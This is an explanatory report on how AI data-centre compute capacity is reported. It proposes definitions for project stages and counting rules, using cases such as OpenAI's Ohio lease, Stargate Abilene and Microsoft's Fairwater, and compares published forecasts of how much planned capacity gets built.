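# Reporting AI Compute Capacity: Project Stages, Units, Dates and Accelerator Counts

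## What a claim about AI computing capacity states

AI computing capacity is the amount of specialised hardware, and the electricity to run it, that a company, a site or a country can use to train and run artificial intelligence systems. The hardware sits in data centres. According to *AI data centers*, an overview by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks these sites, the record for the largest single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024.

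Companies state their AI computing capacity in units of electrical power or in numbers of chips. The figures appear in earnings calls, lease announcements and permit applications, and many are for buildings that do not exist yet. Two companies can each announce a gigawatt when one has only leased undeveloped land and the other has a gigawatt of machines running.

### From land to running chips

A project starts with land, and developers look first for a site with enough electricity. Being close to users matters much less, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, because a model takes far longer to compute an answer than a network takes to carry it.

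The developer next needs permits. In the United States a data centre normally needs an air-quality permit because its backup diesel generators pollute, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists water and building permits among the other usual requirements. The site also needs power. A utility runs lines to a substation there, or the developer builds a power plant next door, and large projects often do both. Developers have to order transformers and secure turbines well before any computers are installed.

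Contractors then clear the ground and raise the building, with cooling equipment around it or on the roof. An AI data centre needs a lot of cooling because one rack of 72 recent Nvidia chips draws more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data centre. Fans cannot remove that much heat, so liquid coolant runs through metal plates on the chips. The chips arrive late in the process and cost the most. Epoch AI estimates a cost of $38 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment, including $26 billion for servers and networking.

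Installed chips still need testing, which engineers call commissioning, and configuration to the customer's specifications, which can take months. Paid work begins only after testing ends, but outsiders easily mistake this period for operation. In the spring of 2026, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said the company's Fairwater site in Wisconsin was "going live". But Microsoft told a Milwaukee newspaper that the site was not yet online and that start-up work would continue for several weeks. Ed Zitron, a critic of the industry's finances, compared the two statements in his newsletter, Where's Your Ed At.

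How long this takes depends on the size of the site and how soon it can get power. Among the sites in Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), the time from the start of construction to one gigawatt ranged from one year to 3.6 years. Smaller sites can be faster. CNA's *Giga Energy signs $1 billion lease for Texas AI data center* reports that the developer Giga Energy broke ground on a 60-megawatt data centre in Texas in July 2026 and expects it to enter service in spring 2027.

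The steps do not always come in the same order. On 1 December 2026 the developer Hut 8 announced a data centre that will use about 200 megawatts of grid capacity already live at the site, according to EconoTimes' *Hut 8 Launches 200 MW AI Data Center Build-Out*. The company does not expect to finish the project until the second quarter of 2027. Large campuses are also built one building at a time, so chips can be running in one part of a site before construction has started in another.

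### Megawatts, gigawatts and accelerators

A figure in megawatts (millions of watts) or gigawatts (thousands of megawatts) gives the maximum rate at which a site can draw electricity. Epoch AI compares one gigawatt to the power used by about a million American homes, and New York City's demand peaks at 11 gigawatts. Epoch AI estimates that AI data centres use 60 to 80 per cent of their capacity on average, because machines stand idle or need maintenance.

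A data centre's capacity can be correctly stated as either facility power or IT power. Facility power is the most the whole data centre can draw, including cooling and losses. IT power is the part available to servers, storage and networking. Facility power is typically about 1.3 times IT power.

AI computing runs on accelerators, specialised chips such as Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. A new accelerator can do several times the work of an old one, so a chip count alone is a poor measure of computing power. Analysts often convert counts into H100 equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match a set of chips on a stated performance measure.

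### The six parts of a claim

A reader needs six things to understand a capacity figure: the quantity, the unit, the physical boundary, the project stage, the party whose capacity it is, and the date on which the figure was or will be true. The physical boundary specifies whether the figure covers the computers alone, the whole facility, or the power plants that supply it. The project stage is how far the capacity has progressed through the steps above.

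News headlines rarely have room for all six. On 17 August 2026, Deutscher (2026) reported a 20-year lease on the site of a former uranium enrichment plant in southern Ohio, under the headline *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*. OpenAI (2026) published a statement the same day that gives most of the details missing from the headline.

| Part of the claim | Deutscher's headline | OpenAI's statement |
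|---|---|---|
| Quantity | 10 | About 8 |
| Unit | Gigawatts | Gigawatts |
| Physical boundary | Missing | IT power |
| Project stage | Missing | Lease signed; permits, environmental reviews and financing still to come |
| Party | OpenAI as tenant, SB Energy as landlord | The same, with Nvidia as the only chip supplier |
| Date | Missing | First 800 megawatts in 2028, construction through 2032 |

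The 10 gigawatts in the headline is actually the new electricity supply for the site, as the body of the article makes clear. Data Center Frontier's *PORTS-Pike Takes Shape as an 8-GW AI Infrastructure Model* (2026) reports that roughly 9.2 of the 10 gigawatts would come from gas-fired plants, and that the developer is so far seeking permits for only the first plant, of up to about 2 gigawatts. The same mix-up occurs with the first phase, which Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Locks In Lease for Huge Data Center in Ohio*, a reprint from the Wall Street Journal, puts at "around 5 gigawatts of power" and OpenAI's statement puts at 4.25 gigawatts of IT power.

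Even the fuller statement is incomplete, because OpenAI doesn't specify whether the 800 megawatts due in 2028 are IT power or facility power. If they are IT power, the first phase is a tenth of the lease. If they are facility power, the usual 1.3 ratio of facility to IT power leaves about 615 megawatts for computers.

The missing stage matters most to readers who skim the headline, because "leases" suggests that a building already exists. In August the project still lacked permits. Ohio's environmental agency had judged one water-quality filing incomplete in July, and the federal schedule set a late December 2026 target for finishing key reviews. The stage would also affect payments. Under draft terms that Pike County (2026) released for public comment in November, the developer would pay local schools and other public bodies about $5.4 million a year for each "operational" building. That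 comes to $92 million a year if all seventeen possible buildings are running, or $10.8 million if only two are.

Naming the party is difficult because several companies usually share one project. Near Turkey, Texas, for example, Lancium supplies a campus with a one-gigawatt grid connection, and QTS would build and operate up to eleven data centres there, according to Data Center Frontier's *The AI Infrastructure Split Screen*. The companies that finance such a site and the customer that rents it have their own reasons to mention the same gigawatt, so a reader who adds up announcements will count it several times.

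A complete claim can be short. Epoch AI's record for OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, lists two buildings as operational on 24 March 2026, with 206 megawatts of IT power and 288 megawatts of facility power, on chips that Oracle owns and OpenAI uses. Zitron, who harshly criticizes Epoch AI's estimates for other sites, used his own sources and reached almost the same figure, with two buildings of about 103 megawatts each. A later Epoch AI figure for the campus is 824 megawatts of IT power, four times as much. Developers had described it throughout as a 1.2-gigawatt project. Each of these numbers is correct for some measure or stage of the project, so a journalist could have used any of them for "Stargate Abilene" in 2026.

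### An example campus

This example uses an invented campus of ten identical buildings, each with 100 megawatts of IT power and 130 megawatts of facility power. The chips are also invented, and each draws one kilowatt and is rated at 2.5 H100 equivalents. The table shows the campus on 30 September 2026.

| Stage | Buildings | IT power (MW) | Facility power (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational (chips installed, tested and available for work) | 2 | 200 | 260 |
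| Energised (power available, half the chips installed) | 1 | 100 | 130 |
| Under construction | 3 | 300 | 390 |
| Approved (permits and power agreement in place) | 2 | 200 | 260 |
| Planned (a permit or power agreement still missing) | 2 | 200 | 260 |
| **Whole campus** | **10** | **1,000** | **1,300** |

The owner can truthfully report 1.3 gigawatts for this campus by counting every building at facility power, and a sceptic can truthfully report 200 megawatts by counting only the operational buildings at IT power. The larger figure is 6.5 times the smaller one. Project stage accounts for a factor of 5 and the choice between facility and IT power for a factor of 1.3, so a reader who can learn only one missing detail should usually ask about the stage first. Other ways of counting give figures in between, such as 780 megawatts for every building where work has begun, at facility power.

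### What investors, grid operators and regulators need

Investors want to know when a site will earn money and what it will cost before then. They can work out most of this from the project's stage and dates. OpenAI will start paying for the Ohio site only as completed capacity becomes available, so SB Energy must finance years of building first. Investors also need to know what a megawatt figure covers, because rents and building costs are usually worked out per megawatt. CNA's *Hut 8 signs $9.8 billion AI data center lease* reports that Hut 8 has leased 704 megawatts of IT capacity at a Texas campus for $19.6 billion over 15 years, or about $1.9 million per megawatt per year. The company also describes the campus as one gigawatt. Dividing by that figure instead would give $1.3 million, which understates the rent by 30 per cent.

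The same mistake distorts cost estimates. At Epoch AI's $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, the whole example campus would cost $38 billion. Treating its 1.3 gigawatts as IT power would raise the estimate to more than $49 billion.

Some companies give investors less information than this. *Microsoft’s profit jumps 32% despite big increase in spending* (Martin, 2026) reports that Nadella told investors in October 2026 that Microsoft had added 24 data centres in the latest quarter. That many data centres could have almost any total power capacity. Earlier in the year he had said that the company "added another gigawatt of capacity this quarter". Zitron asked Microsoft whether that capacity was in use and earning revenue, but received no answer. He then searched announced sites and concluded that Microsoft had not added that much. His search does not settle the matter because, as he partly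 concedes, it would miss unannounced sites and space that Microsoft rents from others. Investors cannot check the claim either, because it does not specify a boundary or a project stage.

Grid operators have to balance supply and demand, so they need to know how large a load will be and when it will arrive. They need the figure for facility power, because the grid must also supply the electricity for cooling. At the example campus, three buildings have power and could together draw up to 390 megawatts once the third has all its chips. An operator who relied on the 200-megawatt figure would expect about half that load, while one who relied on the 1.3-gigawatt figure would prepare for more than three times that load and would still need to know the year each of the other seven buildings will connect.

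Errors of this kind affect household electricity bills. In some regions, utilities pay power generators a reservation fee that depends on forecasts of demand, so a forecast of AI load can raise costs before anyone builds a data centre, according to *Five Concerns About AI Data Centers, and What to Do About Them* (2026) by ITIF, a Washington think tank. Regions that pay generators only for electricity delivered do not face the same increase.

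Regulators concerned with the most powerful AI systems need to know who can run very large AI workloads. Epoch AI estimated in November 2025 that the largest training run two years later could use about 2.5 million H100 equivalents. A single site could be enough for that, since Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* projects 5.1 million at one campus by the end of 2028. A regulator could not tell from the power figures or the name on the building who would control that campus. At New Mexico, as at Abilene, Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. Outsiders find the user hardest to identify. Epoch AI's database lists a chip owner for 86 of its 96 sites but a user for only 71, and it labels some of those entries as guesses.

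### What detail gives away

Companies have reasons to withhold some of the six parts. From a chip count by model, rivals could learn what a company had been able to buy and from whom. If the count included dates, they could also estimate when the company could begin its next large training run. If a landlord names its tenant, competing landlords know whom to approach. In the leases above, Hut 8 and Giga Energy disclosed megawatts, dollars and delivery dates but did not name the customer. The tenant in Hut 8's December lease develops frontier AI models, which makes it the kind of company a regulator would want to identify.

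A company gives up some secrecy when it publishes the details that make its claims comparable with other companies' claims, and how much it gives up depends on the detail. Chillers and substations are visible in satellite images, so withholding a figure in megawatts hides little from a determined rival. Chip models, customers and delivery schedules are much harder to see from outside, so publishing them reveals more.

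## Planned, approved, under construction, energised, operational

The industry has no fixed definitions for terms such as "under construction". A developer may use it for a cleared field, a poured foundation or a finished building that has no chips yet.

The US already classifies power plant generators by project stage. Owners of plants of one megawatt or more report each generator's status as of 31 December to the US Energy Information Administration (EIA). Its codes run from generators with no permit applications, through approvals pending and approvals received, to construction, completion and commercial operation. Nothing equivalent appears to exist for data centres. EIA (2026) announced pilot surveys of data centres in March, but they cover energy use at companies that already operate them. The definitions here therefore follow the order of EIA's codes and borrow parts of the schemes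 that data-centre analysts and grid operators use.

### The five definitions

The table defines the stages for a single building. Each stage ends with the event that starts the next one.

| Stage | Starts when | Evidence | Ends when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned | The developer proposes the building in public or in a filing | Press release, zoning request, permit application, request for a grid connection | The developer holds every required permit and a signed power agreement |
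| Approved | The developer holds every required permit and a signed power agreement | The permits and the agreement | Crews start on the foundations |
| Under construction | Crews start on the foundations | Inspection records, dated photographs or satellite images | Power for the computers becomes available to the building |
| Energised | Power for the computers becomes available to the building | The utility's approval to energise, or an on-site plant in service | All the chips are in place, tested and available for work |
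| Operational | All the chips are in place, tested and available for work | Test records, the customer's acceptance, revenue from the building | The owner closes the building or takes its chips out of service |

A project can count as planned on the basis of a press release alone, and it can stay planned for years. Scollard's *Data Center Dataset Schema and Definitions* describes the scheme of the research firm Wood Mackenzie, which has 13 statuses, seven of them within the planned stage, from "Disclosed" to "Local Approval". Most readers of capacity totals need less detail than that, but one distinction is useful. For power plants, Global Energy Monitor, a research group, separates projects that exist only in plans or press releases from projects whose developers have taken concrete steps, such as applying for permits. This kind of distinction makes a large difference in Texas. Data Center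 Frontier's *ERCOT Puts Texas AI Megawatts to the Test* reports that ERCOT, the state's main grid operator, had 445.8 gigawatts of applications from large power users in April 2026, but had no engineering studies to review for 321 gigawatts of that.

An approved building has both its permits and its power agreement. Wood Mackenzie's "Permitted" status requires only the permits, so it can include a building with no electricity supply. A closer match is "committed" capacity, which the research company DC Byte's *Global Data Centre Index* (2024) defines as capacity for which the developer has secured land, power and government approval. But DC Byte also accepts projects that lack some of these if the operator has "a strong and reliable track record". Including those projects may improve a forecast, but the definition here leaves out reputation because outsiders can't check it the way they can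 check a permit.

A stage could also require a signed tenant. Blazheska (2025) writes in *Data Centres Are Now the World's Most Competitive Infrastructure* that DC Byte's committed stage includes an anchor tenant "in some cases". A developer without a tenant may be unable to raise money, but a company that builds for its own use has none. A separate yes-or-no field for a signed tenant would show investors the risk without naming the customer.

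Analysts disagree about when construction starts. The International Energy Agency (IEA) looks for land clearing or construction in satellite images. By that measure, about one-fifth of US data-centre projects with on-site gas power had started, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. Wood Mackenzie counts from the day a developer breaks ground. The US Energy Information Administration does not count site preparation as construction. DC Byte waits until contractors are installing mechanical and electrical equipment, which in a large building happens long after the first digging.

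Using foundations to mark the start of construction is a compromise between using land clearing and using mechanical equipment. A developer can clear land at little cost and then leave it empty, so clearing is weak evidence that a building will follow. Waiting for the mechanical equipment would leave buildings with walls and roofs in the approved stage. Microsoft's Lyle Creek site in North Carolina shows how much the choice matters. Microsoft dates the start of construction there to March 2024, but in February 2026 it said that its contractor would begin initial site preparation "once weather conditions allow", as Ed Zitron reported in Where's Your Ed At.

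"Under construction" also covers everything from a bare slab to a nearly finished building. EIA uses one code for generators that are up to 50 per cent complete, measured by construction time, and another for those further along. Data-centre owners could do the same, but this method overstates the progress of projects that will finish later than their owners expect. If a building has been going up for 12 months and its owner expects to finish in another six, it counts as two-thirds complete, but if the work will actually take another 18 months, it is only 40 per cent complete.

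A building is energised once it has a power supply that can run its computers, not just the small supply builders use for tools and lighting. Installation and testing come next, so a building can stay at this stage for months. The example campus's half-filled building counts as 100 megawatts energised, even if some of its chips are already working. Counting it as operational would overstate working capacity by at least 50 megawatts. An owner who wants the working part of a half-full building counted as operational can report its data halls (the rooms that hold the servers) separately, provided each has its own power and cooling.

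ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, uses nearly the same word with a different meaning. In its *Large Load Interconnection Status Update* (2026), "observed energized" projects have approval to energise and are fully operational, and ERCOT measures each by the highest load it has ever drawn. A separate category covers projects that have approval but are not visibly operating. Data Center Frontier reports that by April 2026 the first category stood at 5.9 gigawatts and the second at 3.2.

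ERCOT also publishes a lower figure for almost the same group of projects. Its March 2026 update shows 9,042 megawatts with approval to energise but only 3,883 megawatts in use, counting each project's highest load within a single month. (The slides date that month to March 2025, which looks like a misprint.) ERCOT's other figure for power in use is two gigawatts higher, and the difference seems to come mainly from counting all-time peaks instead of monthly ones. A low reading could mean an unfinished building or a finished one with idle machines, so meter data alone can't separate energised buildings from operational ones.

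Operational capacity is capacity that could work on the reference date, whether or not anyone is using it. DC Byte likewise counts capacity as "live" whether or not the operator has a tenant for it, but its definition is based on the power and cooling available to servers, so a hall with no servers can be live. *Counting Real AI Capacity* (Bajarin, 2026) sets a stricter test, requiring a "real megawatt" to be power-secured, equipment-procured, commissioned, AI-ready and billable. Bajarin's example is a campus that has its chips and substation but earns nothing because the only crew qualified to certify the racks is busy elsewhere.

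That campus would also fail the definition used here, because its chips are untested. The two definitions differ only on working chips that have no paying customer, which Bajarin's test excludes. Investors have good reason to prefer that test, but a regulator who wants to know who could start a very large training run also has to count idle chips. Companies should therefore report revenue separately from project stage.

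Most data-centre schemes include little detail on how the operational stage ends. Analysys Mason's *Data centre database* (2026) has a status for decommissioned sites. For generators, EIA separates retired units from units that are out of service but due back within the next calendar year. AI buildings will probably need both categories, because owners replace old chips with new ones. During the replacement, the building returns to the energised stage.

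### How existing schemes divide the same campus

The *State of AI Report*, an annual survey of the industry, publishes an index of Nvidia chips by owner, with figures up to 1 October 2026. It sorts the chips into "deployed", "installing" and "announced". The report's *Compute Index Sources* does not count delivery as operation. On 10 September 2026, Oracle told investors that it had delivered 131,000 chips to the Stargate campus in Abilene in one quarter, and that six of the eight buildings had gone to the customer. The index lists those chips as "installing".

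However, its evidence for deployment is uneven. It lists 550,000 chips as deployed at SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 site based on a post by Elon Musk. It leaves another 440,000 under "announced" because the post does not establish that even the first 220,000 of them are in racks. The "announced" category is also very broad, including both chips that a company has already ordered for delivery within weeks and government systems that are still on paper.

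Grid operators divide projects by their electrical connection. NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, describes three stages in *Risk Mitigation for Emerging Large Loads* (2026). "Interconnection evaluation" lasts from the request for a connection until both sides sign the agreement. "Integration and commissioning" lasts until the site first receives power from the grid, and "operations" lasts until the site closes. These boundaries suit an organisation concerned with sudden changes in load, but they don't show whether the building holds any chips.

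The next table matches these schemes to the five stages. The megawatts are the example campus's IT power.

| Stage | MW | Wood Mackenzie | DC Byte | State of AI Report | NERC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planned | 200 | Seven early statuses | Early stage | Announced | Interconnection evaluation |
| Approved | 200 | Permitted | Committed | Announced | Integration and commissioning |
| Under construction | 300 | Construction | Committed, then under construction | Announced | Integration and commissioning |
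| Energised | 100 | Construction | Live | Installing | Operations |
| Operational | 200 | Operational | Live | Deployed | Operations |

The match is approximate. A planned building that has a grid agreement but lacks a water permit, for example, would already be in NERC's second stage. Even so, the energised building has a different status in almost every column. Wood Mackenzie counts finished buildings under test as "Construction", so its total for that status would be 400 megawatts. DC Byte's construction total would be 300 megawatts at most, and lower if any of the three buildings still lacked mechanical equipment. Running capacity would be 200 megawatts in two of the schemes and 300 in the other two.

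Epoch AI's database lists a future data centre only if construction has started and the project has a significant chance of completion, which in practice limits most of its forecasts to the next two or three years. However, the rule applies to whole sites, so once work starts on a campus's first building, the forecast for the campus can include buildings that are still only planned. The sum of Epoch AI's forecasts is therefore not the total capacity under construction.

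Companies' categories do not match those in the table. "Contracted" power can belong to a building at almost any stage, and each company defines "active" power differently.

### Counting rules

Owners should classify each building, not the whole campus. Epoch AI's record for Abilene on 24 March 2026 is a good model. Two buildings were operational. Buildings 3 and 4 looked complete but were not fully operational, and the number of parked cars outside suggested that work was continuing. They were energised if they had power and under construction if they didn't, and the owner could easily have reported which. Building 5 had light construction activity and building 6 lacked chillers, so both were clearly under construction.

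One campus can also contain very different kinds of building at different stages, in which case no single stage or opening date describes the whole site. At its Prometheus site in Ohio, Meta brought five conventional data centres online between 2020 and 2023, then began larger buildings designed for AI. More recently it started putting up tents powered by off-grid gas turbines, according to Cleanview, a company that tracks data-centre projects.

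If a database has records for both campuses and the buildings on them, an analyst who added them all together would count many megawatts twice. Scollard explains that Wood Mackenzie avoids this by defining a "site" as either a campus or a data centre that doesn't belong to one, so adding up sites counts each megawatt once.

Each megawatt should also appear in only one stage, unless the owner says the figures are cumulative. Both methods are legitimate, but they give very different numbers for the example campus.

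| Stage | IT power in this stage only (MW) | IT power in this stage or a later one (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| Planned | 200 | 1,000 |
| Approved | 200 | 800 |
| Under construction | 300 | 600 |
| Energised | 100 | 300 |
| Operational | 200 | 200 |

The owner could truthfully say that the campus has either 200 or 800 megawatts approved. DC Byte publishes a cumulative figure like the second, called "qualified capacity", which adds live, under-construction and committed capacity and would be 800 megawatts for this campus. A reader who adds cumulative figures together counts some capacity more than once. The right-hand column sums to 2,900 megawatts, almost three times the size of the campus.

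Owners should also report paused and cancelled buildings. Without them, the record overstates how often projects succeed, and nobody can work out how much planned capacity gets built. Wood Mackenzie distinguishes projects that the developer cancelled, projects that the developer withdrew from the permit process, and projects that a regulator denied. For generators, EIA has one code for cancellation and another for indefinite postponement. Global Energy Monitor's nuclear tracker records whether the owner announced the delay or cancellation, or whether researchers inferred it from a lack of progress.

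A paused building should keep its stage and be labelled with the date work stopped. If work stopped on one of the example campus's three buildings under construction, the owner would report 200 megawatts under construction and 100 megawatts under construction but paused. The campus total would stay at 1,000 megawatts. If the owner cancelled one of the planned buildings, the total would fall to 900 megawatts, and the owner would list 100 megawatts as cancelled from the planned stage.

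Owners and researchers also need to agree on how long work at a site can stop before the project counts as paused. Any limit is arbitrary. A three-month limit would identify stalled projects quickly but would also count some ordinary winter breaks as pauses. Six months seems a reasonable default, provided the record includes the date of the last visible work so that readers can apply a different limit.

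### Hard cases

Fermi America plans to build Project Matador, a data-centre campus near Amarillo, Texas, with 17 gigawatts of capacity and its own power plants. In April 2026 the company's website stated that it had completed the first stage of construction. Cleanview compared satellite images from successive months and found no progress, and no vertical construction on any of the data-centre buildings. Energy Central, an energy-industry site, pointed out that the project by then had no tenant, no buildings and no chief executive, a few months after the company had raised $746 million in a stock offering. Cleanview later explained in *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants* that Fermi could not raise the money to build without a tenant.

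Earthworks may have justified Fermi's claim under the IEA's test, which counts land clearing. They wouldn't justify it here, because this report requires foundations for a data-centre building. Without foundations, every building at Matador was planned or approved, depending on its permits and power agreements. If some buildings had foundations that the images did not show, those buildings would be under construction but paused. Either way, no megawatts would be both under construction and in progress.

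Microsoft broke ground on its Fairwater site in Wisconsin in September 2023. According to Epoch AI, work on the second phase paused in January 2025, and Epoch concluded that the phase would take longer than planned. Epoch later forecast that the first phase would be operational in March 2026 and the whole site by September 2027. An annual report for 2025 would list the second phase as under construction, with a note that work paused in January and the date it resumed, if it did.

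Images from April 2026 showed one building that appeared to be operational and a second under construction. According to Zitron, buildings 3 and 4 still looked like concrete slabs. A slab is a foundation, so they too were under construction, and paused if nobody was working on them. Zitron puts the design capacity in the permits at 117 megawatts for the first building and about 719 megawatts for buildings 3 and 4 together. The first figure is disputed, since Cleanview puts the first phase at 400 megawatts. By either estimate, most of the site's capacity was unfinished, which a count of buildings alone would not show.

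The first building looked operational from above, but Microsoft was still doing start-up work there that spring, so it counts as energised.

**Partly running campuses called "operational" or "open".** According to Zitron, Amazon described Project Rainier, its Indiana campus, as "fully operational" in October 2025, when seven of a planned 30 buildings were running. He also criticises CNBC for announcing that Stargate Abilene was "open" when one of its eight buildings was in use. He believes such wording is intended to mislead, but it could also be careless, since CNBC gave the number of running buildings in both stories, though well below the headline. Either way, a reader could assume that all of Rainier's reported 2.2 gigawatts was running, when seven buildings come to about 510 megawatts if all 30 are alike. Under the building rule, Amazon would have reported seven operational buildings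 and given a stage for each of the other 23.

Vantage Data Centers, a developer, has run eight gas turbines at a site in Virginia since September 2025, after the local utility said a grid connection would take many years. Cleanview reports that the turbines supply all of the site's electricity and that Vantage plans to connect to the grid eventually. Under NERC's wording, operations begin when a site first receives power through its grid connection, so this site would still be in the commissioning stage after more than a year of running on its own power.

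The definitions here allow any source of power, so a building that runs on turbines can count as operational. The source still matters, because a grid operator needs to know that the site draws nothing from the grid now but will become a large new load later, and an investor needs to know whether the owner has a right to keep the turbines. Such cases are not rare. For example, xAI has bought or leased mobile turbines with a combined capacity of 1.5 gigawatts for its two Colossus sites.

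Some developers start work on a building while they wait for a permit, usually to save time, so the building skips the approved stage. Physical work should decide the stage, because a half-finished building is more than a plan, but the record should also name the missing permit. In New Jersey, the cloud company Nebius has a $17.4 billion contract to supply Microsoft with computing in nine instalments. Seven of them depend on a 400-megawatt on-site gas plant, and Cleanview reports that Nebius has had trouble getting an air permit for it. A record that described the site only as under construction would omit the problem most likely to delay it.

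### Separate columns for site and power

Two columns, one for the building and one for its power supply, would make both Vantage and Nebius easier to describe. The power column needs four possible entries: no agreement, agreement signed, supply under construction, and supply available. It should also show whether the source is the grid, a permanent on-site plant or temporary generators.

The main argument against a second column is that the five stages already indicate a building's power status. An approved building has a signed agreement, and an energised one has a supply. For a building that connects to an existing grid substation on schedule, the column would repeat what the stage implies.

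A data centre and its power supply often progress at different speeds. OpenAI's Stargate campus in New Mexico is supposed to run on a 2.45-gigawatt on-site gas plant, but the state has blocked the pipeline that would have fuelled it. Cleanview reports that satellite images suggest the campus will miss its 2027 target. Gas plants in general face long waits for equipment. Global Energy Monitor (2026) found that developers had pushed back the start year for roughly 45 gigawatts of proposed capacity in the first half of the year. More than half of the gas projects for data centres had no named turbine or engine manufacturer, and nearly a quarter had no start year.

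The capacity of a campus's power supply can also differ from that of the campus itself. The IEA estimates that an on-site gas plant has to be 30 to 70 per cent larger than the load it serves to be reliable. One building at the example campus, with 130 megawatts of facility power, would need a plant of 169 to 221 megawatts. The whole campus would need 1.7 to 2.2 gigawatts, and reporting the plant's capacity as the campus's would overstate it by as much as 70 per cent. The size of a grid connection can also overstate a campus's current capacity, because developers often ask for a larger connection than they need at first and fill the building with servers gradually. The connection may also be delivered in stages, and ERCOT's *Questions and Answers About the Large Load Interconnection Process* (2025) warns that a customer may be unable to energise its full load on the date it requested.

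A single column also puts very different buildings in the same stage. Under the five definitions, a building that lacks only electricity and a bare slab beside a live substation are both under construction. The first could be running within months of getting power, while the second still needs walls, cooling equipment and chips. Hut 8's December project has a live grid supply but no finished building, and at New Mexico construction is ahead of power. Separate columns for power and construction would show this difference and reveal little confidential information.

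## How much planned capacity gets built

Developers propose far more data-centre capacity than they build, so anyone who includes planned capacity in a total needs to estimate how much of it will open. Published estimates differ widely, partly because they measure different things. Some give the share of capacity that builders have started, some the share that will open late, and some the share that will never be built.

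### Starts, delays and cancellations

In June 2026 the investment bank Jefferies estimated that American developers were due to open 24 gigawatts of data centres that year but were building only 12. Builders had not started on up to 80 per cent of the capacity planned for 2027 and 2028, according to ServerNews, a Russian trade site that summarised the findings. Jefferies thought 15 to 20 gigawatts a year was realistic.

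Large data centres typically take 12 to 18 months to build, according to Sightline Climate (2026), a company that tracks energy projects. Most of the 12 gigawatts that builders had not started by June will therefore not be finished in 2026. The 80 per cent figure is weaker evidence of delay, because builders do not have to start a data centre due in late 2028 until 2027.

In February, Sightline counted 777 data centres worldwide that were each larger than 50 megawatts and had been announced since 2024, with a combined capacity of 190 gigawatts. About 140 of them, with at least 16 gigawatts, were due to open in 2026. About 5 gigawatts of that was under construction, and the other 11 had only been announced. Sightline predicted that 30 to 50 per cent of the 2026 capacity would not open that year. That forecast is optimistic, because 69 per cent of the capacity was not yet under construction,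 and a project that had not started by February would have to be built unusually fast to open on time.

Sightline based its forecast partly on the previous year, when 26 per cent of expected capacity came late. Latitude Media (2026) applies the same 26 per cent to the number of projects, 110 in all. Both can be true only if the late projects were of about average size. Cancellations were much rarer, and Sightline had recorded nine. Despite the delays, almost six gigawatts opened in 2025, a record according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026).

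Uptime Institute, which certifies data centres, tracks publicly announced projects of more than 100 megawatts and compares their progress with the original proposals. In *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026), it expects developers to drop or scale back 51 per cent of the 250 projects proposed worldwide between 2021 and 2024. That figure combines the 3 per cent already cancelled with the 48 per cent that were uncertain, delayed or stalled, so it is mostly a judgement about projects that could still recover. At 12 per cent of the projects, part of the campus was running.

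Uptime also expects developers to use only a quarter of the power they have proposed, assuming that half the projects will be built and half of those will reach their planned power. This calculation leaves out the power used by campuses that open at a smaller size. If those campuses reached half their planned power on average, and all the projects were equally large, the result would be about 37 per cent. The estimate also relies on a short record. Proposals from 2025 alone came to 181 gigawatts, compared with 125 gigawatts for the previous four years combined.

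The widest reported gap between planned and running capacity comes from Cleanview's data. In January 2026, a Reuters column by Gavin Maguire reported that developers had filed plans for just over 150 gigawatts of new data centres in the United States, which had just under 15 gigawatts running. This ten-to-one ratio shows how ambitious the plans are, but it can't be used to estimate how many will succeed, because it compares future projects with buildings that other developers finished years ago.

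SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells its own data-centre forecasts, disputes the claim that half of the American capacity due in 2026 is in trouble. In *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) trace the claim to a Bloomberg article that used Sightline's US figures of about 12 gigawatts due and 5 under construction. They reply that the two largest cloud companies alone were building more than 5 gigawatts for themselves. In their view, Sightline's list is weighted towards big public announcements by inexperienced developers, whose projects are delayed most often.

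Data City, a proposed 5-gigawatt campus in Texas, was supposed to open 300 megawatts in 2026, but satellite images showed no work there. A tracker that included the announced capacity would now record a delay to a project that was never close to starting. Cloudburst, another Texas developer, planned 50 megawatts for 2026 as the first part of a 1.2-gigawatt site, but some published estimates counted all 1.2 gigawatts for that year.

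SemiAnalysis's second argument is that its forecast for the end of 2026 changed over six months by only about 1 per cent for sites that the largest cloud companies build themselves and by less than 5 per cent for rented sites. This stability doesn't show that the forecast is accurate, and the firm has an interest in defending its product. SemiAnalysis also documents delays at projects that were well under way. The New Jersey site that supplies Nebius had a target of 100 megawatts by the end of 2025, but about 25 were running in mid-December.

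Several news outlets misreported Sightline's figures. *Nearly half of US data centers planned for 2026 are facing delays* (Sims, 2026) applied the worldwide 16 gigawatts to the United States and changed "delayed" to "delayed or canceled". In July, *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026* (Patrizio, 2026) attributed the same 777 projects and 5 gigawatts to a firm called Currence. Currence is Sightline's new name, according to the company's newsletter, CTVC (*The IPO boom is back, baby!*), so the July article repeated the February count. The newsletter also makes a much stronger claim, that roughly half of announced American capacity will never be built.

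### Why the totals disagree

Estimates of capacity under construction range from 5 to 60 gigawatts. The property company JLL counted 35 gigawatts in North America in its report on 2025, according to *Texas Poised to Overtake Virginia as America's Data Center Development Capital* (Pascus, 2026). SemiAnalysis estimated 60 gigawatts in October 2026 in *Datacenters 2027*, an article on the global build-out (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel, 2026).

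| Count | Area | Projects included | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleanview, January 2026 | United States | Plans in state and local filings | 150 GW planned, under 15 GW running |
| Uptime Institute, January 2026 | World | Over 100 MW, proposed 2021 to 2024 | 51% to be dropped or scaled back |
| JLL, February 2026 | North America | Under construction, any opening date | 35 GW |
| Sightline Climate, February 2026 | World | Over 50 MW, due in 2026 | 5 of 16 GW under construction |
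| Jefferies, June 2026 | United States | Due in 2026 | 12 of 24 GW under construction |
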